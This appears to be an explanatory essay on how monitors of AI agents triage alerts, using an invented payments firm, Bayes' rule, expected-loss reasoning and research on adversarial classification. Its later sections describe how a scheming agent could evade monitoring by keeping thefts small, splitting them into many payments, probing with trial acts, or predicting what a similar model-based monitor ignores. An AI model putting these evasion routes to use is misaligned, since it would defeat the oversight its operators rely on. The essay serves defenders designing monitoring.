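# When AI monitors dismiss alerts because the flagged attack looks implausibly small

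## What a monitor weighs when it judges an alert

An AI monitor is a model, program or person that reviews another AI system's actions and raises an alert when one looks suspicious. Companies rely on monitors because AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, now do far more than people can watch. Nearly all alerts are false, so a person or system has to choose which ones to examine more closely. It is easy to judge alerts by the size of the act, since a very small theft or very minor sabotage hardly seems worth an attacker's trouble.

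Suppose a firm's AI agent makes 10,000 payments a day. A monitor flags 80% of the thefts and 1% of the honest payments, or 100 honest payments a day. The firm's reviewers can check only 20 alerts a day. One alert concerns a $40 payment to an account that appears on no invoice. The monitor ranks this alert near the bottom on the grounds that a thief would have taken more.

The firm is invented, but agents of this kind exist. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) describe agents that are authorized to spend money and settle payments without a person confirming each one. (Both work for Gordon AI, which develops fraud detection for such agents.) On the payment systems they measured, nobody can reverse a settled payment.

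### From a record of actions to an alert

Many monitors for AI agents are language models working from written instructions. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, define a monitor as a model and a prompt. Their monitor reads a transcript of the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, and what the tools returned. They remove the agent's private reasoning from the transcript because it can be unreadable or inaccurate about why the agent acted. The monitor writes out its reasoning, then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

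A monitor's conclusions depend heavily on how much of the record it reads. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe any monitor by its view (which part of the record it reads), its cadence (how often it gives a score) and its scoring rule. A monitor with a narrow view of the $40 payment has the amount, the payee and the missing invoice, but it needs a wider view to tell whether the same account also received $40 yesterday. Srivastava and Paul similarly distinguish between evidence from a single request and evidence from an agent's history. In their benchmark, even "large" and "small" depend on history, because each agent's spending limit is between 2.5 and 12 times its own typical payment rather than an absolute amount. The same five-cent payment therefore exceeds one agent's limit and is unremarkable for another. The $40 payment would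 be enormous in their data, where the median payment was $0.007, and it counts as small at the firm only because the firm's other payments are larger.

A score becomes an alert when it crosses a threshold, which usually depends on how many alerts the operator can review. Pramod and colleagues let the operator set the threshold to match the capacity of human reviewers. Srivastava and Paul set their thresholds using only clean traffic, to keep false alarms within a chosen limit, regardless of how many attacks are caught. They apply one limit to the whole set of detectors, because seven detectors each allowed to flag 10% of honest activity would together send 47% of it to review.

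Ranking is the other common method. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on using weaker models to watch stronger ones, tells the monitor in its instructions that auditors will see only the most suspicious 1% of scores, that a missed attack succeeds, and that a false alarm uses up audit time needed for a real attack. Under this rule, whether an alert gets reviewed depends on the other alerts in the queue. The firm in the example combines both methods. A threshold yields about 100 alerts a day, and ranking then selects 20 of them for review.

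An alert can be escalated, which leads to more expensive review or a pause in the activity, or dismissed, which closes it with no further review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the standard picture of how AI companies monitor the agents they use in-house: people examine the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. In practice, software makes most of the decisions before any person looks. An April 2026 alignment risk update from the AI company Anthropic described a second stage that filters out common kinds of false alarm, summarises what remains and passes the most concerning cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors now flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week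 and that people still review about 50. That is one flag in 2,000, compared with one in five at the firm.

The filters between the monitors and human reviewers get less scrutiny than the monitors do. GovAI points out that Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag test attacks, but not how often alerts about those attacks pass through the later filters and reach a person. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) add in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the company sometimes updates its filters without checking how many true detections the change loses. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its human reviewers had also, in some cases, dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer than they should have been.

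So at the firm, 80 alerts a day go unread, whatever anyone intends. The monitor effectively dismisses these alerts by ranking them too low, and a sentence such as "a thief would have taken more" can be enough to put an alert among them.

### Bayes' rule and the $40 payment

Whether that sentence deserves so much weight depends partly on three quantities. The base rate is the share of all acts that are attacks. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent acts that the monitor flags, here 1%. It differs from the share of alerts that are false, which is above 99.9% in this example. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the act is an attack than if it is innocent. The monitor flags 80% of thefts and 1% of honest payments, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 80.

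Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when stated in odds:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1 payment in 100,000 is a theft, so the odds before any evidence are 1 to 99,999. The flag multiplies those odds by 80, to about 1 to 1,250, so about 1 flagged payment in 1,250 is a theft. Counting cases gives the same result. Over 100 days the agent makes a million payments, of which 10 are thefts. The monitor flags 8 of the thefts and about 10,000 honest payments.

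The monitor can then account for the payment's size. If 2% of past thefts were under $50, compared with 40% of false alarms, a small amount has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 (2 divided by 40), and the chance that the $40 payment is a theft falls to about 1 in 25,000. By the same figures, the chance that a flagged payment of $50 or more is a theft rises slightly, to about 1 in 770.

The multiplication gives an accurate result only if the ratios are accurate. Strictly, the 2% should be calculated from thefts that the monitor flagged, and this figure matches the one for all thefts only if the monitor catches small thefts as readily as large ones. If the missing invoice triggered the flag, it cannot also count as further evidence, because the factor of 80 already includes it.

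The base rate does most of the work, and it is the number the firm is least likely to know. With the monitor and the size evidence held fixed, the answer moves by orders of magnitude:

| Share of payments that are thefts | Chance that a flagged payment is a theft | Chance if it is also under $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 80 in 81 | 4 in 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 25,000 |
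| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 250,000 |

The conditions in the top row are normal in a laboratory test, though they may look absurd for a payments business. Storf and colleagues built test sets in which half of the transcripts show an agent scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal its operators did not give it. Alerts from the same monitor would nearly always be right in such a test and nearly always wrong at the firm. Storf and colleagues expect scheming to be rare in real use, and conclude that the false alarm rate determines whether a monitor can be deployed at all. Pramod and colleagues avoid measures of accuracy that shift with the share of attacks in the data, and instead report how many attacks a monitor catches at a fixed false alarm rate.

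The example's other figures are close to published ones. In its April update, Anthropic reported that one of its monitors flagged 1.2% of internal traffic. The same monitor caught between 72% and 97% of the bad behaviour in several sets of staged or synthetic transcripts. A likelihood ratio based on those catch rates applies to real attacks only to the extent that the staged and synthetic ones resemble them.

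There is little evidence about the base rate itself. One indication is a search that Anthropic described in September 2026, after some of its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe, or one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. The first pass selected for internet access rather than suspicious behaviour, so this figure should not be read as the base rate of AI misconduct. The count also excludes less severe acts, which are the kind at issue here.

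### Three meanings of "too small"

When a monitor or reviewer calls an act too small to be an attack, that can mean any of three things. Each needs different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

The phrase may mean that the act is probably innocent, which is what the likelihood ratio of 0.05 supports. Because this claim is about frequencies, the firm can check it against its own records of thefts and false alarms, at least for the thefts that somebody discovered. The claim can also go out of date. If 20% of next year's thefts are under $50 and the false alarms stay as they are, the ratio rises to 0.5, and the $40 payment is a theft about 1 time in 2,500.

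It may instead mean that the harm would be slight. That doesn't change the probability of theft. A 1-in-1,250 chance of losing $40 is an expected loss of about three cents, far less than the cost of a reviewer's time, and a firm might ignore a $40 loss even if the theft were certain. But the harm is slight only if the loss stops at $40. The agent that made this payment makes 10,000 a day, and if it diverted the money on purpose, the rest of its work is in doubt too. Anthropic acknowledges in its April update that many small misaligned actions by a model could add up to something catastrophic, or that small actions could enable a more consequential one later. The amount of a single payment doesn't show whether the payment is part of such a series.

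The phrase may instead mean that the act does not fit the expected attacker. Defenders have an attack profile, a picture of what a real attack would look like, including its size. "A thief would have taken more" is a claim about that profile. Discounting means giving an alert less weight because the act does not match the profile. A discounted alert is not always dismissed, but with 20 places for 100 alerts it often will be.

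The monitor's reasoning is weakest when it moves from "does not fit the profile" to "probably innocent", because that step holds only if real attackers resemble the profile. Where a firm has long records of theft, it can draw the profile from those records, and the step is mostly sound. No comparable record exists for AI agents. GovAI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain what a misaligned model might do, and that the results are informative only if those attacks resemble real ones. The 2% in the example is therefore a guess about attackers, and an attacker who learns the profile can act in ways that don't fit it.

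One of these claims can be false while the others are true. Suppose the firm discovers that the unknown account belongs to a convicted fraudster. The $40 payment is now very probably a theft, but the direct loss is still slight and the amount is still less than the monitor expected a thief to take.

Defenders who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do with the alert. Some think discounting it is sound, because size is evidence like any other and scarce reviews should go to the alerts most likely to be real. Others object that the attacker chooses the size, so a defender who drops alerts about small thefts lets the attacker safely steal small amounts. A third group would keep these alerts, add up the amounts over time and send a random sample of the alerts to full review.

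## The case for discounting alerts about small acts

People who would discount the $40 alert accept that small thefts happen, but they argue that the firm can review only 20 of 100 alerts a day and that reviewing this one will almost certainly find nothing. The argument is older than AI agents, and much of it comes from computer security, where analysts have long worked through queues of mostly false alerts.

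### Rare attacks and the false alarm rate

The statistical part of the argument comes from Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagines a small site with a few dozen computers and one security officer, who also has other duties. The computers write about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of what users and programs did) a day. Two attempted break-ins a day leave traces in about 10 records each, so the base rate of break-in records is 20 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000.

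Suppose a detector catches all 20 intrusion records and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. It then raises 20 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so two-thirds of its alerts are real. If it catches a more realistic 70% of the intrusion records, that share falls only to 58%. The false alarm rate matters far more. At 1 in 1,000, even a detector that misses nothing raises about 50 false alerts for each real one, so only 2% of its alerts are real. Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms at that rate.

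Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends more on suppressing false alarms than on recognising intrusions. In published tests, several detectors had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high by this standard. At his imagined site, only between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alerts would be real. He acknowledged that his base rate was subjective and that his model covered only one kind of intrusion. But his conclusion would hold even if the base rate were far off. With ten times as many intrusions, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce five false alerts for every real one.

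The payments firm's monitor catches 80% of thefts, and 1 payment in 100,000 is a theft. By the same calculation, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 125,000 for half of its alerts to be real. The Anthropic monitor flagged 1.2% of internal traffic, which is about 1,500 times that target rate.

If the monitor can't separate thefts from false alarms well enough on its own, its alerts have to be sorted afterwards, and size is one way to do it. In the example, 40% of false alarms but only 2% of thefts are under $50, so dropping every alert under $50 cuts the daily alerts from 100 to 60. Over 100 days the monitor flags 8 thefts. Reviewers who check 20 alerts a day at random would find an average of 1.6 of those thefts if they picked from all 100 alerts, and 2.6 if they picked from the remaining 60. The strongest argument for discounting is that the firm finds more thefts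 when its reviewers ignore the small alerts.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey, still lists Axelsson's base-rate problem among the main causes of overload. Researchers who build monitors for AI agents now reason as he did. Pramod and colleagues seek the monitor and threshold that catch the most misuse in time while flagging no more than 10% of harmless transcripts. Storf and colleagues compare monitors only at false alarm rates below 20%.

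These limits are much looser than Axelsson's, though the figures are not strictly comparable because one transcript can cover many actions. At a 10% false alarm rate, the firm would get 1,000 false alerts a day, 50 times what its reviewers can handle. Test sets are too small to measure false alarm rates near 1 in 100,000. Storf and colleagues used 7,500 test transcripts, half of them innocent, so a single false alarm would mean a rate of 1 in 3,750.

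### The price of a review

Rarity alone doesn't settle whether to review an alert, since a very unlikely catastrophe can deserve a look. The usual way to combine the two is to compare expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that the act is an attack, *H* the harm if nobody stops it, and *c* the cost of a review. Skipping the review costs *p* × *H* on average. Reviewing costs *c* and, if the reviewer always recognises an attack and stops it in time, nothing more. So the firm should review when

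*p* × *H* > *c*

For the $40 payment, *p* is about 1 in 25,000 once the monitor has taken the amount into account, so the expected loss is $40 ÷ 25,000, or $0.0016. If a review costs $5, the firm would pay roughly 3,000 times what it could expect to save. A review would break even only if the chance of theft were 1 in 8, or if the potential harm were $125,000.

A small amount lowers both the probability of an attack and the harm it would do. The lower harm alone justifies discounting the alert, since the expected loss is only about three cents even if the small amount is not counted as evidence against an attack.

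The formula overstates the value of a review because it assumes that every review of a real theft saves the whole $40. Reviewers make mistakes, and some settled payments are irreversible. Pramod and colleagues account for irreversible harm, such as leaked data, by giving a monitor no credit if its first flag comes after the agent has carried out the harmful goal. A fuller version of the rule multiplies *p* × *H* by the share of the harm that a review would prevent. If the $40 can no longer be recovered, that share is zero, and a review is worth its cost only if it prevents later thefts.

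The firm's reviewers can also examine only a fixed number of alerts, so reviewing one means leaving another unreviewed. A flagged $2,000 payment with a 1-in-770 chance of being theft carries an expected loss of about $2.60, some 1,600 times that of the $40 payment. At $5 a review, neither is worth examining. But if the firm has already paid for 20 reviews, it does better to use one on the $2,000 payment than on the $40 one.

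*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured this kind of saving on 149 test runs of AI agents, 81 of them unsafe. A language model that examined every action flagged 81.5% of the unsafe runs and 11.8% of the safe ones. When a tuned gate selected which actions the model examined, it flagged 72.8% of the unsafe runs and 5.9% of the safe ones, with about 71% fewer calls to the model. The likelihood ratio of a flag rose from about 7 to about 12, but more attacks went undetected. The drop in false alarms is less reliable than the percentages make it look, because it amounts to only four of the 68 safe runs. The experiment also supports selective review only in general, and doesn't show that size is a good way to select.

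### What false alarms do to reviewers

A price of $5 per review also leaves out any effect one pointless review has on the next. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks, and interviewed 21 practitioners at seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 agreed that most detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that are false.

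In the interviews, analysts distinguished real errors from what one of them called benign triggers, where the detection rule works as intended but the activity has a legitimate explanation. Most of the "99%" seem to be benign triggers. One manager had a customer who sold a product called a "drop table", probably a piece of folding furniture. Those words are also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alert, and the team could not switch the rule off. Someone who knows the customer's business can close such an alert in seconds. Discounters want monitors to have that kind of background knowledge, which they think includes the usual size of thefts.

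Alahmadi and colleagues argue that checking these alerts burns analysts out and eventually desensitises them. Their opening example is the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. Target's new detection tool caught the attackers' malware and rated the alert high-risk. A team in Bangalore passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. If a flood of false alarms had taught the Minneapolis team to distrust the tool, which is partly conjecture, then keeping every minor alert can lead a defender to miss major ones. However, Kokulu and colleagues found in 2019 that practitioners did not regard false alarms as a significant problem, and Alahmadi and colleagues conducted their interviews partly to explain the contradiction.

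The experimental evidence for alert fatigue is weaker than discussion of it suggests. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 participants, recruited mainly from university computing courses and mailing lists, each judged 50 simulated alerts about suspicious logins. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The second group took about 40% longer, and a median of 33% of its escalations were correct, compared with 80% in the first group. But the share of real attacks caught did not differ significantly between the groups.

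Most of the drop from 80% to 33% could occur without any change in people's judgment. A person who escalated 83% of real alerts and 21% of false ones would score about 80% in the first group and 39% in the second, because the second group had fewer real alerts. The extra time is better evidence of a burden. The sessions lasted about an hour, which is too short to reproduce months of shift work, and real queues contain a larger share of false alarms. The paper cites an earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which detection suffered only when 99% of the messages were harmless. The share of false alerts at the firm is even higher, at more than 99.9%.

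Analysts already discount alerts informally. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at one European centre six cases each, drawn from their own alerts. The analysts classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83%) but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. The researchers conclude that the analysts relied on intuition, experience or rules of thumb, or else could not put their reasoning into words. An explicit rule about size is easier to test, because a firm can compare a claim such as "2% of thefts are under $50" with its records, which it can't do with an analyst's feeling that a payment looks normal.

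Using a language model to rank alerts does not remove the problem. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, asked eight models to label 178 alerts as real or false and give each a priority from low to critical. Several models recognised most of the real alerts, but they rated too many alerts as serious, which added to the noise they were supposed to reduce.

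### Attacks that would not pay

Axelsson took the rarity of attacks as given. Florêncio and Herley offered an explanation in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They began by noting that most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, though many are careless about security. This would be hard to explain if attackers exploited every weakness they could find.

They answer that someone who attacks people in large numbers has to make a profit on average, not just succeed occasionally. Some people use their dog's name as a password, so knowing it may occasionally let an attacker into a bank account. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. Many attacks that would work against some people are therefore never run as a business.

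Herley developed the argument in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. The attacker's average gain, counting failed attempts, must exceed the average cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into money. Attackers also face a base-rate problem. Suppose 1 target in 10,000 would be profitable and an attacker needs 1 attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 80, like that of the firm's monitor, would be too weak. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that attacks requiring effort for each victim make sense only against targets of unusually high value, so most people never experience them.

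This gives the firm a reason to expect few $40 thefts. A thief needs an account to receive the money, a way to make the agent pay it, and a way to move the money on. If all that costs $200, a thief who steals $40 once loses $160. This reasoning is especially useful when there is no record of past attacks, as with AI agents, because a defender can still ask which thefts would be worth committing.

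Herley restricts his argument to attackers who want money, so it has little bearing on an AI agent that covertly pursues some other goal. It also gives no reason to dismiss attacks whose cost barely rises with each additional victim, which he calls scalable and thinks everyone needs to defend against. An agent that makes 10,000 payments a day could probably repeat a $40 theft at almost no extra cost. He also notes that stolen bank passwords are hard to turn into money because banks can reverse most transfers, but that obstacle disappears where payments are final. His argument is therefore a much stronger reason to discount an isolated small theft than one an attacker can repeat at little cost.

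### Which features may lower an alert's rank

Discounters accept that some of the alerts they discount will be real. They argue that this doesn't make discounting reckless, because the firm leaves 80 alerts a day unread under any policy. If it refuses to consider size, it reviews a different 20 alerts, and in the example it finds fewer thefts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alert is expensive when intruders are rare, and that ignoring alerts makes the detector useless.

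The reply is right about review budgets. Any defender with more alerts than its reviewers can check ranks them somehow, even if only by order of arrival. The open question is which features should lower an alert's rank, and by how much.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested several ways of ranking alerts on eight sets of security alerts. They assumed that analysts work down a ranked list until their time runs out, and measured the probability that a real alert ranks above a false one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Ranking by severity, meaning how serious the detection rule's author considered the suspected attack, scored 0.72 on average, with wide variation between datasets. Combining severity with four other features scored 0.92. Those features were how many alerts came from the same machine or user in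 a short time, how many different rules produced them, how rare that type of alert was, and whether it recurred on a regular schedule.

Of these features, severity is the closest to size, though the two are not the same. The result suggests that how bad an act looks is of some use in ranking alerts but is a poor basis for ranking them on its own. Most of the data came from test environments with staged attacks, so the exact scores may not hold for a working company, let alone for AI agents.

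Someone who discounts alerts about small acts can still let other evidence outweigh size. If size has a likelihood ratio of 0.05, it should lower the odds of theft by a factor of 20, and other evidence can raise them again. For the $40 payment to be worth a $5 review, the firm would need further evidence about 3,600 times as probable under theft as under innocence. A confession would be strong enough, and proof that the payee had stolen from other firms in the same way might be. A rule that deletes alerts under $50 would discard the payment before anyone could add that evidence.

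### What the case assumes

One assumption here is that past attack sizes predict future ones, but the decision to skip reviewing a single payment barely depends on it. If every future theft were under $50, a small amount would be evidence of theft, and the chance that the $40 payment is a theft would rise to about 1 in 500. The expected loss would then be 8 cents, still far below the cost of a review.

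The case for discounting depends far more on the assumption that the visible act is the whole harm. If the probability stays at 1 in 25,000, a $5 review becomes worthwhile once the total loss behind the alert reaches $125,000. That equals 3,125 payments of $40, less than a third of the payments the agent makes in a day. The expected-loss rule is still correct in such a case, but it should be applied to the total loss rather than to $40.

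The case also depends on attackers not changing their behavior in response to the rule. The thieves in the firm's records chose their amounts without knowing that the monitor would discount anything under $50, and a thief who knew might choose a different amount. Even Axelsson, who accepts the arithmetic of rare attacks, expected that makers of commercial detectors would fail to keep their detection rules secret and that skilled intruders would vary their methods to evade them. *Back to Basics* instructs its monitor to assume that the agent knows everything about the monitoring process and may try to exploit the monitor's reasoning.

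## The case against discounting: the attacker chooses the size

Opponents of discounting accept Bayes' rule and the comparison of expected losses, but they dispute the likelihood ratio of 0.05 for a small amount. A thief needs the money to reach an account he controls, so an unfamiliar payee is hard to avoid, but he can choose whether to take $2,000 or $40.

If attackers know or guess that the monitor dismisses small acts, small acts become the safest kind to commit, and attackers who can change their methods will switch to them. The firm's records of past thefts then no longer describe current ones, because the rule the firm based on those records has changed how attackers behave.

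### The $40 payment once thieves know the rule

Suppose thieves learn that small thefts are dismissed, and 90% of thefts are now under $50, up from 2%. Honest payments have not changed, so 40% of false alarms are still under $50. A small amount now has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 (90 divided by 40), which makes it weak evidence of theft. The chance that the $40 payment is a theft rises from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 560.

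That increase alone still does not justify a $5 review of a single $40 payment. Repetition alone would not either. If the payment is one of 1,000 like it, $40,000 is at stake, but at the old chance of 1 in 25,000 the expected loss is $1.60. Together, the two changes raise the expected loss to about $72, far more than the $5 review. They are likely to occur together, because a thief who gives up a $2,000 theft needs 50 payments of $40 to take the same amount.

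The $72 figure is right only if a review would save the whole $40,000. If payments can't be reversed and half of them have been made, the review can save only about $36 on average. Once fewer than about 70 payments remain, the review is no longer worth $5.

The effect on the review queue is just as large. Reviewers who pick alerts at random find 1.6 thefts in 100 days, whether or not thieves adapt. Ignoring alerts under $50 raises that number to 2.6 before thieves adapt but lowers it to fewer than 0.3 afterwards, because about 7 of the 8 flagged thefts are then among the alerts that nobody reads.

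The firm might not notice the change. Its reviewers would find about one theft a year, always of $50 or more. The records would contain no small thefts unless some came to light another way, such as through a supplier's complaint. An analyst who recalculated the likelihood ratio from those records would discount small payments even more heavily.

### Classifiers that change what they classify

Computer scientists have studied this problem most closely in spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats it as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The paper's standard filter assesses an email much as the firm's monitor assesses a payment, combining a likelihood ratio for each word to classify the message as spam or not. The adversary knows the ratios and looks for the change that gets the message through with the least effort. If that change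 would take more effort than getting through is worth, the adversary leaves the message unchanged.

They tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages. Once simulated spammers could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. A filter that anticipated the additions missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. Anticipating the changes helped less when the spammers could replace words with synonyms. The standard filter then missed 408 spam messages, and the filter that anticipated the replacements missed 164.

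The anticipating filter's method also works for payment sizes. The filter judges a message by counting all the original messages that a spammer would have turned into it. At the firm, thefts under $50 would include the 2% of thefts that were always going to be that small, plus any larger ones that thieves shrank to avoid notice. If nine-tenths of the other thieves shrink theirs, about 90% of all thefts will be under $50. A defender can therefore estimate the new share before anyone has recorded a small theft, although the estimate depends on a guess about how many thieves will adapt.

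Regular retraining is a less dependable remedy. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for handling gradual change in data assume the change does not depend on the classifier. In their simulation of repeated rounds, the two sides' strategies never stabilized, and words that helped spammers in one round stopped helping in the next, then helped again. A firm that recalculated every year what a payment's size indicates could go through the same cycle, treating small payments as reassuring one year and suspicious the next.

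Repeated retraining can produce a stable classifier if people respond to it weakly enough. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey research on predictions that alter what they predict, such as a forecast of light traffic that draws drivers onto the road. They define sensitivity as how far the data shift when the model changes. Below a certain sensitivity, and under some mathematical conditions on how errors are scored, retraining converges on a stable model. That model can still be a poor one, because it is only the best for the data that its own use produces, a situation Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber.

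Related research covers people who want a favourable decision but are not criminals. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books. In the formal model, the decision-maker publishes a classifier, and each person then changes their features if the benefit exceeds the cost. The decision-maker can therefore rely more on features that are harder to fake.

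They tried this on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that spammers could easily change the number of words but would be reluctant to remove web links, because removing one may lose the sale. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when the simulated spammers made only small changes.

How much an attacker gives up by keeping an attack small depends on whether they can repeat it. A thief with only one chance gives up $1,960 by taking $40 instead of $2,000, but one who can repeat the theft gives up far less.

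Real people adapt less completely than simulated spammers. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A phone app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them if they appeared to be, for example, high earners. When participants learned how the decision rule worked, standard models lost 23% of their predictive performance on average. Models that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change lost about 8%. People manipulated text messages more than calls, which cost more. If attackers behave like this, a discount for size would lose some but not all of its value.

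Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, argue that a decision-maker should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than the data seem to justify. This makes manipulation less rewarding, which keeps the data more informative. In one illustration, a naive decision-maker gives a measure a weight of 1, and repeated re-estimation lowers it to 0.7. The best weight is 0.6, even though the data at that point would appear to support 0.75. Their model is about matching decisions to people's characteristics, and its exact numbers don't carry over to theft. But it does support giving size some weight, though less than past records suggest.

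### What the attacker has to know

This requires the attacker to know, or at least suspect, that small acts get less scrutiny. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew everything relevant about the other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied how much an attacker would have to learn. They found that an attacker could efficiently learn enough about simple classifiers. Hardt and colleagues also doubt that secrecy is a robust defence, because information leaks out and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions.

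A discount for small acts is especially hard to keep secret because it rests on common sense. A thief can work out that defenders expect thieves to prefer large sums.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make the same objection to ranking terrorist attacks by probability. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender has prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, the attacks the experts considered most likely have no chance of happening.

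Rios and Rios Insua describe this as one side of a dispute. Ezell and colleagues had defended ordinary probabilistic methods, arguing that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, whether the subject is a terrorist or a bridge. Brown and Cox reply that an attacker acts on his own knowledge, which may differ from the defender's.

Their reply applies even if the defender's analysis stays secret. In one invented case, attack B has a 60% chance of success and attack A a 30% chance, so the defender expects B and protects only against that. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he will switch to A the 40% of the time that it won't. Protecting partly against both attacks then saves 576,000 lives on average, while protecting only against B saves 540,000.

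A defender can hedge in the same way without knowing whether attackers have adapted. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of fraudsters who discover that huge transactions attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. Its method treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain, simulates many possible attackers, and weights each attack by how often it comes up in the simulations.

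The firm could do a rough calculation by hand. If thieves have moved to long series of $40 payments, a review prevents an expected loss of about $72. If they haven't, it prevents almost no loss. A $5 review is therefore worthwhile if the firm thinks there is at least a 7% chance that thieves have adapted. That threshold doubles to 14% if a typical series is half over by the time anyone reviews it.

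An AI agent may be better than a human thief at guessing what a monitor ignores, because the monitor is often a similar model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from three developers to judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and concluded that their mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

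The similarity extends to guesses about quantities, which are closer to what an attack profile contains. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked an Anthropic model and a Google model to estimate, before seeing any data, how strongly various factors affect outcomes such as house prices. The two models' errors had correlations between 0.93 and 0.99, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. Much of this correlation arose because both models reported each factor's effect on its own instead of holding the other factors fixed.

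*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. One explanation it offers is that the models learned the same assumptions about how common things are because their developers trained them on much of the same text. An agent that estimated what size of theft would look implausible might therefore arrive at the same answer as the monitor.

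This evidence is indirect, since none of these experiments asked a model to predict which alerts a monitor would dismiss. Hossain and colleagues also found far less overlap in errors between the leading models and smaller open-weight ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. So an agent's own assumptions may be a poor guide to those of a much weaker monitor, though a capable agent could still reason about how a weaker model thinks.

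Agents could also learn from earlier outcomes, for example by keeping notes between tasks on which of their acts led to a pause. Training could produce the same result without any reasoning by the agent. If a developer penalises behaviour that a monitor flags and escalates, the bad behaviour that survives may be the kind that the monitor lets pass.

### Why a real attack may look small

At a 1-in-560 chance of theft, a $5 review breaks even once the total loss behind an alert reaches about $2,800. Before thieves adapted, the figure was $125,000. Several kinds of attack could put a loss of that size behind a $40 payment:

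- It may be a trial. A thief who wants to find out whether an account works, or whether anybody reacts, risks little by starting small. The loss that matters is the theft that follows.
- It may be one piece of many, as in the series of 1,000 payments. This is a piecemeal attack, and no single payment in it reveals the total.
- It may be the visible edge of something larger. A monitor that reads only payment records could flag $40 while the agent is also copying customer data, which those records would not show.
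- It may be aimed at a sensitive point. If a first payment makes an account a trusted payee, its importance has little to do with the amount. The same is true of a one-line change to a file that controls access.

In all four cases the attacker has a plan. But the reasoning that "a thief would have taken more" applies only to a competent thief, and an attacker may be clumsy. He may take $40 because he misjudged an opportunity or lost his nerve.

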